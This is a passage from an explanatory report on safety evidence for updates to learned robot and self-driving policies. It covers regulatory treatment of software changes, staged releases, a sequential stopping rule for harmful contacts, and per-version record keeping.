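The sections on driverless testing and on deployment don't require the miles to come from a single software version. A company that retrained its driving model five times during testing could apparently count the miles of all six versions. Even if one version drove all 50,000 miles, that would be only 1/5,500 of the 275 million miles it would have to drive without a death to show a death rate below that of human drivers. Most of the evidence about rare events therefore has to come from the safety case.

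Once a company has a deployment permit, seven kinds of change require an amended application, an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, at least 25,000 test miles. They are changes to the level of automation, the types of road, the area, the days or hours of operation, and the make or model of vehicle; an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed; and the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog. A software update is not on the list, so a company that retrains its whole driving model for the same roads and hours does not have to apply.

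Carmakers objected to reporting every software version in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a letter about an earlier draft of California's rules. They argued that this was impractical because companies sometimes update test software several times a day. The adopted deployment rules require quarterly reports of the miles each commercial vehicle drove, but not of its software version. The DMV can ask for the version number when it investigates an incident.

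The California DMV has other ways to learn about an update. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that manufacturers must refine the safety case throughout the system's life. The department can also restrict or suspend a permit if the vehicles prove unsafe.

For cars that customers own or lease, the rules bar the manufacturer from letting the self-driving system operate on public roads until the car has installed any required update that the manufacturer has validated and released. An old version with an excellent record may therefore have to stop driving when its replacement comes out.

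In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally need a new FDA submission when a software change could significantly alter safety and effectiveness (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*). For devices that use AI, manufacturers can instead submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application each time, although other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

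A robot developer could write a similar plan before training version B. The plan might cover fine-tuning on new demonstrations of the same tasks, but it would not cover a new gripper. It might also state the regression suite, the number of new trials and the result that would block release.

Planning also matters under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

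This definition would not cover retraining that the robot's manufacturer planned, even if it changed every movement the robot makes. A customer's modification could qualify if, for example, the customer fine-tunes the robot to handle knives and then has to add a guard that requires changes to the robot's safety controls.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong decision by limiting how much work version B does before anyone checks the results. As part of the approval, Waymo's safety board decides which driving conditions to include, how quickly to extend the release across the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how to divide that mileage among cities.

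The table shows a possible release plan for version B, assuming each robot completes 96 trials a day. The fourth column shows how many harmful contacts to expect if version B's true rate is 3 in 1,000 and nobody intervenes.

| Stage | Robots and days | Trials | Harmful contacts at 3 in 1,000 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 20 robots, 2 days | 3,840 | 0 | Deviations from version A under current conditions |
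| Supervised operation | 5 robots, 3 days | 1,440 | 4 | The results of version B's own actions |
| Small fleet | 10 robots, 5 days | 4,800 | 14 | Behaviour without an operator ready to step in |
| Wider use | 100 robots, 5 days | 48,000 | 144 | Rarer failures and more varied sites |

In shadow running, version A controls the robot while version B receives the same camera images and computes actions that the robot does not carry out. Like replaying old logs, this can't show what would happen after version B first chose a different action from version A. But the images show current customers and lighting, and the developer can check that version B computes its actions quickly enough on the robot's own hardware.

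In supervised operation, version B controls the robot and an operator stands ready to stop it. The developer has to decide beforehand how to count those stops. Suppose 1,440 trials end with no harmful contact and three stops. Treating the stops as harmless gives an upper limit on the harmful contact rate of 2.1 in 1,000, while treating all three as prevented contacts gives 5.4 in 1,000. Recreating the situation behind each stop with a dummy hand can help show which figure is closer.

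The small fleet should work at sites that represent those in the later release. The developer could give each type of site a share of the trials, as Waymo does with mileage in different cities.

A staged release lets the developer rely less on version A's record. If the 1,440 supervised trials are clean and the operator never has to intervene, version B needs another 1,555 clean trials to meet the requirement on its own evidence. Ten robots would complete them in less than two days. Until then, the decision to remove the supervisor depends on an argument that version A's evidence carries over to version B. If that argument is wrong and version B fails 3 in 1,000 trials, those 1,555 trials would cause about five harmful contacts on average.

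### A stopping rule for live failures

The developer needs a rule for withdrawing version B if it causes too many harmful contacts. Withdrawing it permanently after the first one would be too strict, because the requirement allows a rate just under 1 in 1,000, and a version with that rate has a 71% chance of causing at least one harmful contact in 1,249 trials. The developer should still investigate every harmful contact immediately and withdraw the version if the cause is a serious fault.

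For the overall rate, a sequential test can compare 1 in 1,000 with a clearly unacceptable 3 in 1,000. After n trials with k harmful contacts, the developer calculates

X = 3^k × e^(−0.002n),

and stops version B if X reaches 20. The 3 is the ratio of the two rates, and 0.002 is the difference between them. X starts at 1, triples with each harmful contact and shrinks by about 0.2% with each trial.

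The developer therefore stops the release if a third harmful contact occurs by trial 150, a fourth by trial 699 or a fifth by trial 1,249. The deadline for each further contact is about 549 trials after the previous deadline. As with the N-SCORE test, the chance of stopping a version whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower is at most 5%, however long the developer keeps checking.

Repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every trial does not keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. A version that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 trials would have about a 13% chance of triggering a false alarm within 1,366 trials, and the chance would keep rising.

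The sequential rule pays for this protection by reacting slowly to a moderate increase in the failure rate.

| True rate of harmful contact | Stopped by trial 150 | Stopped by trial 699 | Stopped by trial 1,249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 16% | 34% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 19% | 92% | over 99% |

If version B causes 3 harmful contacts per 1,000 trials, the rule needs about 2,600 trials on average, during which about eight such contacts would occur. The developer should therefore also set alarms for more frequent warning signs, such as near misses and high contact forces. Growth forecasts can supply an expected rate for some of these signs.

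Version B may be unsafe even if it doesn't trigger the rule. Only strong evidence that the failure rate is too high triggers the rule, whereas approval needs evidence that the rate is low enough. For example, two harmful contacts in 1,249 trials would not trigger it, although the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 5 in 1,000.

Reporting delays also matter. A hundred robots complete 9,600 trials a day. If they send their results only at night, a version that fails 3 in 1,000 trials would cause about 29 harmful contacts before the developer could apply the rule, compared with about three for ten robots. Robots should report harmful contacts immediately, and the developer should keep version A ready to reinstall.

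The count must restart for each version. If the developer carried X over from version A, that version's 3,000 clean trials would have reduced X to 0.0025. Version B could then cause a harmful contact in each of its first eight trials without triggering the rule, which would normally stop it at the third.

### Keeping a separate record for each version

Robots in one fleet may run different versions on the same day, so a date alone doesn't show which policy produced a result. The assessor needs an entry like this for every version.

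| Item | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, the parent version and the safety settings | To identify the system that ran the trials |
| The robots, sites and dates | To assign each trial to the right version |
| Trials by task and release stage | To compare the trials with the operating conditions and separate out supervised ones |
| Harmful contacts, near misses and operator stops | To calculate failure rates under different ways of counting |
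| Trials with missing logs | To see how many failures might be absent |
| Trials used to train or choose a later version | To exclude them from replay |
| Credit taken from earlier versions, with the reason | To avoid counting the same trials twice |
| The date and reason for any withdrawal | To keep failed updates in the developer's history |

It is easy to count trials twice when the evidence for each version includes trials from earlier ones. Suppose a team counts version A's 3,000 trials at half weight when assessing version B, which adds 1,500 to B's own total. For a later version C, the team counts B's new total at half weight and also counts A's original trials at half weight. A's trials now count at 75% of their full value, with 25% coming through B and 50% directly. That is more than they counted for B, even though C is further from A.

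Adding up the whole fleet's trials can hide a dangerous update completely. In this invented example, a company has released four versions:

| Release | Trials | Harmful contacts | Rate per 1,000 | 95% upper limit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30,000 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Second | 50,000 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Third | 20,000 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Latest | 1,000 | 3 | 3.00 | 7.7 |
| All versions together | 101,000 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

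The company could truthfully report 101,000 trials and a rate well below 1 in 1,000. But 99% of those trials tested earlier policies, and the latest one has failed at three times the limit. If that rate continued, the fleet average would not reach 1 in 1,000 until the latest version had run about 43,500 trials and caused about 130 harmful contacts.

California's quarterly mileage reports could not reveal this problem by themselves, because a vehicle's total may include miles driven on several software versions. If crash reports named the version, they would show how many failures each one had, but calculating a failure rate would also require the miles each version drove.

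Fleet totals are still useful for describing the past. Favarò and colleagues distinguish predictions made before a release from measurements made afterwards, which can confirm or contradict those predictions. The total of 16 harmful contacts in 101,000 trials shows how often the company's robots have hurt people, and it may support confidence in how the company develops its policies. But a safety claim about the latest version has to start from that version's own record of three harmful contacts in 1,000 trials.
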